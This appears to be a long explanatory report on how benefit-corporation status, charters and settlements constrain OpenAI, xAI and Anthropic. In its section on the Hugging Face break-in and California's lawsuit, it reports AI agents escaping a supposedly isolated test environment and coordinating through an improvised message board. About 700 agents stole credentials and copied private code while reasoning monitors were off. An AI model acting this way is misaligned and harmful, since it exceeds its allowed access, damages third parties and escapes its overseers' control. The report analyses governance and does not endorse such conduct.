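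| Term | Does the PBC statute supply it? | Who can enforce it | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission is the PBC's public benefit | Only the duty to name some benefit | Large stockholders, including the Foundation; the attorneys general | Charter amendment, with the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | No | The Foundation, and perhaps other stockholders; the attorneys general | Charter amendment, with the Foundation's approval |
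| The Foundation appoints and can remove directors | No | The Foundation; the attorneys general | Charter amendment, with the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice; or the Foundation gives up Class N |
| The committee can halt releases | No | The Foundation, under its contract; the attorneys general | The Foundation and the PBC agree, after notice to the attorney general |
| The attorneys general receive notice | No | The attorneys general | In California, written consent of both sides |

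### Arguments over the settlement

Jennings defended the settlement, saying it "requires primacy for safety and security" and keeps OpenAI's resources working for the public. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that charitable assets served their intended purpose and that OpenAI would stay in California. OpenAI calls the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The PBC can sell ordinary shares with no cap on profits, and the Foundation gained a stake that was worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026.

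The attorneys general had also preserved much of what the December 2024 plan would have given up. Even Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on that plan, though it maintained that the restructuring was contrary to the charitable mission. The two sides compare the settlement with different alternatives, since it is much stricter than the PBC OpenAI first proposed but looser than the LLC it already had. The attorneys general could have defended the LLC in court, but they might have lost and then had no say over the terms.

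Not For Private Gain's most serious criticism is that every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. To change the PBC's mission, these directors first decide, as PBC directors, whether to propose the change, and then, as Foundation directors, whether to approve it. They owe duties to stockholders in the first role and to the public in the second. If most of them are more loyal to the business, the Foundation's right to choose the PBC's directors mainly protects those directors from outside investors.

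OpenAI says that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance". Separate boards might quarrel, and Foundation directors who never saw the business up close might learn of dangers too late. The attorneys general accepted most of the overlap but required annual training on directors' separate duties. They also required a second Foundation-only director within a year, though the other directors could still easily outvote the two.

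EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit the settlement in May 2026, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). It later asked for an investigation of OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a chip company. Russell reported in *The Sacramento Bee* that the coalition considered the deal evidence of self-dealing by senior leaders.

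### The first year of compliance

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It found OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It considered OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: putting the mission first on safety, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

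The best evidence that the structure works is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the Safety and Security Committee had formally asked for models to be delayed twice, that its requests for more data had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had resisted. The committee has therefore used its power even though this somewhat hurt the business, but OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or for how long. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they were unwilling to do.

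Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. That description is hard to reconcile with a settlement that gives the nonprofit final authority on safety.

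By September OpenAI had not named a second Foundation-only director, and the deadline was late October. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors it added in July, joined both boards, and they run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A large customer may want new models quickly, but the MOU lets the PBC's own board decide whether such a relationship compromises a director's independence. The first annual report on the mission had not appeared either.

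The coalition also criticised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, so it did not reflect the new structure or the committee's power to stop a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking this newer framework, but it omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities in certain fields.

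OpenAI disputes at least one complaint on the coalition's list, a watchdog's claim that it broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Not For Private Gain credited the company with pausing some training and testing when its model Astra approached critical ability in cyberattacks, and with promising in August to update the framework.

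### The Hugging Face break-in

The settlement's biggest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of unreleased models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

On May 12, agents began leaving one another messages on an improvised message board. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. Around 700 agents then took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face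 had made the attack public. The monitors OpenAI uses to read models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

According to Not For Private Gain, these events cast doubt on whether the PBC puts the mission first on safety. The events do not prove that the PBC broke the safety-only clause, because the clause governs what directors may consider, and staff made the June and July decisions that have become public. The directors may not have known about them. If they did, they could have argued that testing a model's hacking skills serves the mission, because a developer needs to know what a model can do before releasing it.

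The committee's best-known power, stopping a release, was also of little use because these models caused damage before OpenAI released them. It oversees model development too, and could probably have demanded safer testing if someone had told it about the warning signs. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. Kolter's right to see what the PBC's directors see helps little if employees do not pass bad news up to the board. OpenAI did have the committee oversee its investigation afterward.

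### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, naming both the Foundation and the PBC. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the state's law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. Neither claim depends on the PBC's charter or the MOU, and California could bring both against an ordinary corporation. Bonta could also have accused OpenAI of breaking the MOU, or the Foundation's directors of neglecting their charitable duties, but he did not.

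Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored signs of escape, and misled the public about its safeguards. He also says the company broke its internal policies and put growth ahead of safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27 to the public.

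These claims are easier to prove than a breach of the safety-only clause. Bonta does not have to show what directors were thinking, only that OpenAI's practices were unfair or dangerous or that its statements were misleading. The Unfair Competition Law also provides penalties, which the MOU lacks, of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be tiny for a company of OpenAI's size:

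80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices. Such an order could restrict testing more directly than anything in the charter.

The complaint also raises doubts about how much regulators learn through the MOU, which commits OpenAI to giving Bonta's office timely information about its operations. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If this is true, his office still needed the power to demand documents, despite regular meetings with executives.

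OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Not For Private Gain agrees that such incidents are not unique to OpenAI, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, but says OpenAI's was arguably the most serious.

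Bonta keeps his rights under the MOU even though he sued under other laws, because the MOU reserves both sides' rights in any other litigation. He could still bring a claim under it if evidence from this case showed that directors had weighed profit in a safety decision. Other states can sue without such an agreement. Florida's attorney general had already accused OpenAI and Altman of deceptive practices in June, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

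### *Musk v. OpenAI* and the planned listing

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, challenged the restructuring in a separate case. According to Fudan University's *Musk v. OpenAI* (2026), he alleged that OpenAI had broken a contract and defrauded its early donors by abandoning its nonprofit mission for a commercial business close to Microsoft. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of using harassing lawsuits and a "sham bid" for its assets to harm a rival. The trial opened in federal court in Oakland in late April 2026.

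The case did not undo the restructuring. In September, four months after Kolter testified, the Foundation still held its Class N stock and the PBC had not amended its charter. The trial mattered to the debate over benefit status mainly because Kolter and Taylor described under oath arrangements that OpenAI had otherwise kept largely private.

A stock market listing may put more pressure on the terms. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI is reportedly planning one for 2027 or sooner, and wants the company to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive it. OpenAI could sell shares to the public without changing either. Giving new investors a vote in electing directors would require the Foundation's written approval, and a material cut in the Class N rights would also require 21 days' notice to the attorneys general.

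A listing would change who can use the terms, even if the terms themselves stayed the same. New shares would dilute the Foundation's stake, making it easier for other stockholders to remove a director who favoured caution. Stockholders who want more caution would also gain, because $2 million of stock would then be enough to sue over balancing, as at Anthropic.

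## xAI: a benefit corporation that dropped the status

Elon Musk's xAI held benefit status for 14 months at most, and the press didn't report that it had dropped the status until more than a year later. xAI has disclosed nothing like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety-only clause, so its public purpose seems to have depended on Nevada's ordinary rules. Those rules are stricter than Delaware's on reporting and dropping the status, but they give directors about as much freedom.

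### Nevada's benefit corporation law

Like Maryland's law, the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026), which dates from 2013, requires every benefit corporation to pursue a general public benefit, meaning a material positive effect on society and the environment as a whole. A company may add specific benefits, such as improving health or advancing knowledge, but it must still pursue the general one. A Delaware company can instead choose a single narrow purpose. Nevada's broad purpose still leaves room for argument, because directors can weigh harm in one place against good in another. For example, an AI company could argue that its scientific discoveries outweigh its data centre's pollution.

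Directors of a Nevada benefit corporation must consider how a decision affects shareholders, workers, customers, local communities and society, the environment, the company's short-term and long-term interests, and its ability to achieve its public benefit. They need not put any of these first unless the company has said it will give priority to a specific benefit. Delaware directors must balance competing interests, but Nevada directors arguably only have to consider them. For example, a Nevada director could arguably meet the requirement by reading a report on the health of the company's neighbours, even if the director then chose profit. The business judgment rule also protects Nevada directors. They owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help, and they pay no damages if the company fails to produce that benefit.

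The company must send shareholders a benefit report within 120 days of the end of each financial year or together with another annual report. It must also post the report on its website, if it has one. The report must assess the company's social and environmental performance against a standard developed by an independent body, and the board must state whether the company materially failed to pursue its public benefit. The statute lets the company carry out the assessment itself and requires no audit, although The Decoder reported that an outsider has to do it.

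| | Nevada | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A general public benefit, plus any specific ones the company adds | At least one specific benefit |
| Directors' task | Consider a list of interests | Balance three interests |
| Benefit report | Every year, on the website, against a third-party standard | Every two years, to stockholders, with no outside standard |
| Who may sue | A holder of 2% of any class or series of shares, any director, a holder of 5% of a parent company, or anyone the charter or bylaws authorise | Holders of 2% of all shares, or of $2 million in shares if the company is listed |
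| Vote to drop the status | Two-thirds of every class and series, including non-voting shares | A majority of the outstanding voting stock |

Counting each class or series separately can give investors with small stakes a lot of power. Suppose a private company has 900 million common shares and one series of 10 million preferred shares. In Delaware, stockholders would need 18.2 million shares between them to sue over balancing. In Nevada, a single investor with 200,000 of the preferred shares could sue, and holders of just over 3.3 million of them, less than 0.4% of all the company's shares, could stop it from dropping the status.

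The same two-thirds vote applies to a merger that would end the status, and to a sale of substantially all the company's property outside its usual business. A company's charter cannot override these rules.

### What the records show

SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's online business portal, shows that X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023. It lists the company's articles but does not show whether they included benefit status. Reporters first described the status at the end of 2023, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* traces it to a filing from late November. xAI may therefore have been a benefit corporation from the start, as most accounts assume, or it may have held the status for less than six months.

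Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups ‘Benefiting Humanity’* quotes the filing's statement of purpose, which repeats the statute's definition of a general public benefit almost word for word. The clause mentions neither AI nor safety, and a Nevada benefit corporation in any industry could use it.

xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status by May 9, 2024, according to Nevada secretary of state records that CNBC reported on in August 2025. For the change to be valid, holders of two-thirds of every class of shares must have approved it, including any outside investors whose votes were needed. xAI has not published the vote or given a reason.

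CNBC also found that xAI had not delivered the annual benefit reports the law required, according to MediaPost. xAI's benefit corporation status had ended by May 9, 2024, so at most one report can have come due. If xAI's financial year matches the calendar year and it sent shareholders no other annual report, its 2023 report was due on April 29, 2024. Missing that deadline would not have been unusual, since Murray found reports from only eight of 100 active benefit corporations in four other states.

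### The mistaken court filings

Musk and xAI still described the company as a benefit corporation in their lawsuit against OpenAI, at least six months after that status had ended. The *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024), filed on November 14, 2024, called X.AI Corp. "a Nevada benefit corporation" on its first page. Musk signed a statement under penalty of perjury that he had reviewed the facts in the complaint and that they were true to the best of his knowledge. He cited his role as xAI's chief executive as one source of that knowledge.

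OpenAI's lawyers used the same description in their counterclaims in April 2025. Musk's lawyers repeated it on May 22 in a new version of the complaint, which CNBC later cited as a sign that Musk's own attorney did not know about the change. This version is weaker evidence than the earlier one. Toberoff and Parkkinen explain in a footnote to the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) that they carried over most of the old text because a court order had limited what they could amend. The order does not explain why the November 2024 version contained the mistake.

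The description served a rhetorical purpose in a complaint that accused OpenAI of abandoning a public mission for profit. The complaint presented xAI as a public benefit corporation suing to keep AI development safe and responsible "for all stakeholders and society at large", though xAI had by then dropped its own legal commitment to the public. The error probably made little difference to the legal claims, since an ordinary company can also sue a competitor.

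Public documents do not show whether the error was deliberate. Musk had little to gain from a false statement that anyone could check against state records, so an oversight seems more likely. If so, Musk and his lawyers lost track of xAI's legal status for months, which suggests that the status had little effect on how he ran the company.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit concerned mainly with catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, helped reveal the change. It accused xAI of having used the status for publicity, according to TipRanks. On August 28, 2025, xAI described itself simply as "a Nevada corporation" in its trade secrets *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li.

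### Why xAI may have dropped the status

xAI may have wanted to make itself more attractive to investors. It was already planning to raise at least $1 billion when its benefit status became known. It announced a $6 billion funding round on May 26, 2024, 17 days after the date by which the status was gone. By December it had raised more than $12 billion in total, according to the encyclopedia entry *xAI (company)*. Lawyers often rewrite a company's charter for a large funding round, which would have been a convenient time to remove the clause. But no investor has publicly asked for this, and conventional investors have put far larger sums into Anthropic. OpenAI even adopted benefit status as part of an effort to raise money.

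xAI may also have dropped the status to avoid reporting, since it did so soon after its first report probably fell due. But dropping the status did not cancel a report that was already due, and xAI risked little by ignoring the duty. A shareholder or director would have had to sue, and the company would have owed no damages for failing to create a public benefit. A court could have made it pay the plaintiff's legal costs, a trivial sum for xAI. Future reports might have been more troublesome, since xAI would have had to publish an account of its environmental effects while it was building a very large data centre.

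Musk may also have wanted more control. Each new series of preferred shares would have given its holders a separate vote on dropping the status, so waiting until after the funding round would have meant seeking approval from more people. Those holders could also have blocked some mergers and asset sales, and anyone with 2% of a series could have sued over the public benefit. SpaceX's structure in 2026 fits this explanation because it gives shareholders other than Musk very little power, but it is only indirect evidence of why xAI changed its charter two years earlier.

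Planned mergers are the least convincing explanation. xAI did not buy X until ten months after dropping the status, and it joined SpaceX almost a year after that. According to The Information, investors in X were already due in 2023 to receive 25% of xAI, so the two companies had close ties, but this doesn't show that Musk was planning to combine them. A merger also wouldn't have required xAI to give up the status, because an ordinary parent company can own a benefit corporation, as Danone does in North America.

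The timing best fits a routine clean-up of the charter before a large funding round, perhaps also to keep small groups of investors from gaining a veto. This would help explain why Musk and his lawyers later overlooked the change. But this is a guess, and an email from May 2024 could disprove it.

### The turbines in Memphis

CNBC reported that xAI began using dozens of natural gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, a month after it dropped the status. xAI and its supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, had promised pollution controls, but the turbines still lacked them in August 2025. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was suing xAI over alleged violations of the Clean Air Act. MediaPost linked the use of turbines to the dropped status, writing that xAI had changed its approach to the environment without it.

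The order of events does not establish that link. Dozens of turbines take time to arrange, so xAI may have been planning to use them while it was still a benefit corporation. Managers may also have dropped the status because they expected trouble over pollution, but no public document supports this.

If xAI had kept the status, its directors would have had to consider how the turbines would affect the people of Memphis and the local environment. They could still have approved the turbines on the grounds that xAI needed the power quickly and that its research would benefit society as a whole. People living near the data centre could not have sued to enforce the public benefit unless xAI's charter or bylaws allowed it. The Clean Air Act, which the NAACP relied on, applies to ordinary companies too.

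The benefit report was the most useful thing the residents lost. By about the end of April 2025, xAI would have had to post an assessment of its 2024 environmental performance against an outside standard, with the board's opinion on whether the company had failed in its purpose. Residents would have learned little from a vague report, and xAI might not have published one at all. But if xAI had published a report that left out the turbines or admitted that the pollution controls were missing, residents and reporters could have used it against the company.

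A better argument is that the status mattered even without enforcement. Dorff describes benefit statutes as good at reinforcing a purpose that people already hold, and a director who opposed the turbines could have pointed to the company's legal duty to consider its neighbours. This requires a director willing to object. xAI's holding company had only one director by January 2026, and there is no public evidence that anyone on the board in 2024 raised the issue.

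### Grok's sexualised images

Critics could make a similar argument about Grok. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that by February 2026 xAI faced growing scrutiny from regulators after Grok had spread sexualised images. But xAI had given up the status more than a year and a half earlier, so a direct connection is even harder to establish than with the turbines.

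As a benefit corporation, xAI would have had to consider the effects of image generation on its customers and on society, including people who appeared in images without their consent. Its directors could still have released the feature. They would also have had to report on the company's social performance, but a reporting standard written for businesses in general might not have covered harmful images. Laws on privacy, abuse and consumer protection impose more specific duties on companies, whatever their charters say.

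OpenAI's experience is a reason to doubt that the status would have prevented either problem. When its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had benefit status, a stricter safety clause and a committee that could stop releases. At xAI, the status would have come without such a clause or committee, and the directors could have complied by holding a brief discussion.

### From xAI to SpaceX

xAI's merger with X took effect on March 28, 2025, and a holding company, X.AI Holdings Corp., came to own both businesses. On January 31, 2026, the holding company agreed to join SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Bloomberg described it as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue compared with SpaceX, so its shareholders had a strong financial reason to accept.

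SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) set out two mergers, which took effect on February 2. First, a new SpaceX subsidiary merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., which became wholly owned by SpaceX. The holding company then merged into a Nevada limited liability company, now named X.AI Holdings LLC. Most investors received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. Employees and others who worked for xAI could choose $75.46 a share in cash for some of their holdings.

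The holding company's sole director declared the deal fair to the company and its stockholders. If the holding company had been a benefit corporation, the director would also have had to consider workers, customers, society, the environment and the possible advantages of staying independent. The second step would have required approval from two-thirds of every class and series of stock, because Nevada's benefit corporation law covers corporations but not limited liability companies. The director and shareholders might well have approved the same deal, but a minority in any one class could have blocked it.

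SpaceX went public in June 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Buying a stake in xAI on the stock market therefore means buying shares in a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

### What its directors owe now

SpaceX's board now ultimately controls xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a Texas corporation and does not present it as a benefit corporation. SpaceX's directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and have no duty to balance profit against the public's interests.

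Ervine (2026), in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*, quotes SpaceX's aim of making life multiplanetary, partly to protect humanity from threats that could destroy civilisation on Earth. SpaceX's directors can use this mission to explain their decisions, but describing it in a prospectus does not create the duties of a benefit corporation.

Shareholders would struggle to challenge the directors even over their ordinary duties. Ervine, citing the law professor Ann Lipton, explains that Texas law protects directors from liability unless they commit fraud or intentional misconduct, knowingly break the law, or act outside the company's legal powers. The D&O Diary (2026) describes Nevada's ordinary rules as similarly protective, so xAI's directors already had broad protection before the merger.

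SpaceX also bars shareholders from suing on the company's behalf unless they hold at least 3% of its shares:

0.03 × $1 trillion = $30 billion for every trillion dollars of market value

At Anthropic, $2 million of stock meets the threshold for a suit over balancing. SpaceX also requires shareholders to arbitrate their claims, which keeps most disputes out of open court. Fund overseers said in a letter that they knew of no other major American company that had gone public with such a rule (Fortune, 2026).

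Musk held about 85% of SpaceX's votes before the listing, mostly through Class B shares with ten votes each. Class B holders elect a majority of the board, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Like Anthropic, SpaceX can use Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. A director who wanted to delay a new version of Grok against Musk's wishes therefore could not cite a duty to the public and would have little protection from being replaced.

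The structure may soon change again. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that SpaceX confirmed a board committee was evaluating a merger with Tesla, Musk's car company. Parekh estimates that Musk could hold about 74% of the votes in the combined company if the special voting rights carried over.

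## The three charters compared

The terms that bind Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI differ so much that benefit status alone is a poor guide to what each company's directors must do.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI as a benefit corporation, 2023 to 2024 | xAI now, inside SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Delaware | Delaware | Nevada | Texas (SpaceX) |
| Stated purpose | Develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | A material positive impact on society and the environment | No public benefit clause |
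| Directors' duty | Balance profit, the people affected and the purpose | The same, except that only the mission counts on safety and security | Consider a list of interests, including society and the environment | Serve the company and its shareholders |
| Who picks directors | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders' share elects three | The Foundation appoints all of them | Shareholders | Holders of high-vote shares, mainly Musk, elect a majority |
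| Who can enforce | Holders of $2 million in shares; the trust, by replacing its directors | Holders of 2% of the shares; the Foundation; two attorneys general | Holders of 2% of any class or series; any director | Holders of 3% of the shares, and mostly in arbitration |
| Reporting | To stockholders, every two years | To the public, every year | To the public, every year, against an outside standard | No benefit report |
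| Dropping the status | A board proposal and a majority of votes, which the founders hold | A board proposal, a majority of votes and, in practice, the Foundation's approval | Two-thirds of every class and series | Already dropped |

Google DeepMind has a similar mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but is not a public benefit corporation (PBC). *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) classes its parent, Alphabet, as a traditional for-profit corporation. Alphabet's directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, so comparing their decisions with those of a PBC's board is one way to check how much the board's decisions depend on PBC status.

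### A board that delays a profitable model

Suppose testers are worried about a finished model and the board holds it back for six months. The business judgment rule would protect Alphabet's directors if they did this.

Benefit status matters more when caution is expensive and permanent. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) notes that managers of ordinary companies can get away with giving up profit for the public's sake if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional. In a PBC, the sacrifice can be large, obvious and continuing. A board would need the status if it refused ever to sell a kind of model that its rivals were selling and told stockholders they would be poorer for it.

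Public benefit corporation status protects directors from lawsuits, but protecting them from losing their seats takes separate arrangements. At Anthropic, investors angry about a delay cannot vote out the four directors the trust elects. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the whole board, the safety-only clause forbids directors to consider the lost revenue, and the Safety and Security Committee can order a delay the board does not want. xAI's directors had legal room to delay a model in 2023, but no known arrangement protected them from shareholders who disagreed.

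Founders can also protect a board from outside investors without benefit status by keeping shares with extra votes, as Alphabet's founders did, but this leaves the directors dependent on the founders. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

A trust that controlled an ordinary corporation would be weaker than Anthropic's. Hershey, the chocolate maker, is an ordinary Delaware corporation, and a trust holds about 80% of its votes. The trust can choose every director, but according to Fried and Reiter those directors must still put stockholders first. This causes little conflict at Hershey, because the trust funds a school and benefits when the company makes money. If Alphabet set up a trust to protect humanity but remained an ordinary corporation, the directors chosen by the trust would still need a business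 reason whenever caution was expensive. Benefit status would let directors be cautious without a business reason, and the trust would choose directors who wanted to be.

Neither would stop engineers from leaving to build the delayed model elsewhere. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft.

### A board that releases a model its safety staff oppose

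In this case benefit status alone changes very little. Safety staff could protest or resign at either Alphabet or a PBC. The PBC's directors would have to consider the public, but the safe harbour would probably protect them if they had read the staff's warnings and had no conflict of interest.

Nevada's version of the status was slightly easier to enforce. It allows any director to sue over the public benefit, so a single dissenter on xAI's board could have gone to court. A dissenting director in Delaware would need to own enough stock to sue, or have allies who did.

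OpenAI's committee makes the biggest difference. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that under the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal staff group assesses a model's risks, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision. Staff whose objections are rejected can therefore take them to the committee, if they can reach it and its members are willing to act.

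Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Like Kolter, he attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to give OpenAI the second Foundation-only director that the attorneys general required. Most of the other Foundation directors still sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, an emerita law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

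Anthropic's trust works more slowly. Trustees could replace the directors who had approved the release, but a company can release a model in a day, and removing directors afterwards would not recall it. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board the final say on releases. Delaware law gives the board authority over the whole business, so the board could make that decision itself or leave it to managers. If managers decided, the trustees might hear of the dispute only after the release.

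*Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026) points to a different constraint, the duties that securities law imposes on all listed companies, including Alphabet. If a company told investors that a model had passed its safety tests and hid the staff's objections, investors who later lost money could sue over the false statement. They would not need to own 2% of the company or show how the board had balanced competing interests.

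### Controlling holders who want to drop the status

Alphabet is not a PBC, and its managers can rewrite DeepMind's mission statement without asking stockholders. A PBC has to amend its charter or merge to drop its status, which leaves a public record, though perhaps few people read it. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, for example, criticises xAI's conduct as a PBC, although xAI had already given up the status.

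In Delaware, public benefit corporation status by itself does little to stop a controlling shareholder with a cooperative board from dropping it. Nevada lets a minority in any class of shares block that change, but xAI still lost its status.

Anthropic's founders have enough votes to approve a change of purpose, but the trust's directors can refuse to propose the amendment. Even before the listing, it was unclear whether the trust could also veto such a change directly. Fried and Reiter write that it could not, but their summary table lists such a veto.

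The status is hardest to drop at OpenAI, where control rests with a charity that must serve the mission and answer to two attorneys general. But in an interview with Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, Fried said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement because its structure was getting in the way of a listing at a good price. The outcome would then depend on how firmly these elected officials held to terms they had negotiated.

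### Does financial interest always win?

Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University, wrote *Public Good or Private Gain?* for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI and the public interest. The paper compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have similar missions but different legal forms. OpenAI has also changed form over time, which allows a comparison between its earlier and later structures. Lévesque compares these structures with the companies' actions to see whether legal form affects conduct.

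Lévesque concludes that the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. Training and running AI models costs so much that developers must keep raising money, which gives them a strong reason to please investors. The report's announcement claims only that corporate structure by itself does not force companies to live up to their missions.

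Anthropic was a public benefit corporation with a trust when it withdrew its promise to pause. xAI gave up the status altogether, and OpenAI moved to a form that puts the mission first in fewer decisions than before. The company's structure did not prevent the change in any of these cases.

The stronger claim goes too far. Anthropic risked losing a large customer when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, and OpenAI's safety committee asked to delay models that the business would have gained from releasing. No conduct could count against Lévesque's conclusion if its defenders treated every costly act of restraint as good business, on the grounds that restraint protects a company's reputation and so serves its financial interest in the end.

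Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of legal form from that of other differences between them. Alphabet can pay for DeepMind's work out of its advertising profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside investors. If all three behaved alike, legal form might make no difference, or benefit status and the added devices might have roughly offset the heavier financial pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison also leaves out xAI, the only one of the four developers to abandon benefit status.

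The strength of the pressure can also change quickly. Lévesque cites Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz, however, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, so it could have afforded a long delay without asking investors for more. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and will need fast-growing revenue to pay for it.

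Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission before profit, but also to give campaigners new tools, including shareholder activism. Anthropic's listing did both, since it brought in investors who can sell at any time and made it far easier for stockholders to sue over how the board balances competing interests.

### Fried's case against unaccountable guardians

Lévesque worries that the people who guard a company's mission will do too little. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student there, accept that danger but argue that guardians may also do too much.

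Fried and Reiter use "guardians" to mean people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. A company can reward its managers for profit because it can measure profit, but it has no comparable way to reward guardians for benefiting humanity, and nobody can easily remove them for doing it badly. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians may harm investors and set back their own mission at the same time, which they call "Ben & Jerry's risk".

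When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the company's social mission to a board of independent directors who would pick their own successors. For about two decades, Unilever and the board settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Customers boycotted Unilever's products, and several American states sold its securities. According to Gioino, Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months, though other causes may have contributed.

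In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors therefore cost investors money and brought about the result they most wanted to prevent.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, which put the company's whole value at risk. After he returned, all but one of the original directors eventually left, and several of the researchers most concerned about safety left to start potential competitors. Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring did not remove the danger, because the Foundation's directors still choose their own successors and investors cannot dismiss those directors.

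Fried and Reiter therefore prefer the arrangement Anthropic had when they wrote, in May 2026, because its "kill switch" let a supermajority of stockholders end the trust. Knowing this, trustees could push the company towards caution but would back off before they provoked most of its owners. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the switch when humanity was really in danger, partly because investors would fear public anger or government intervention.

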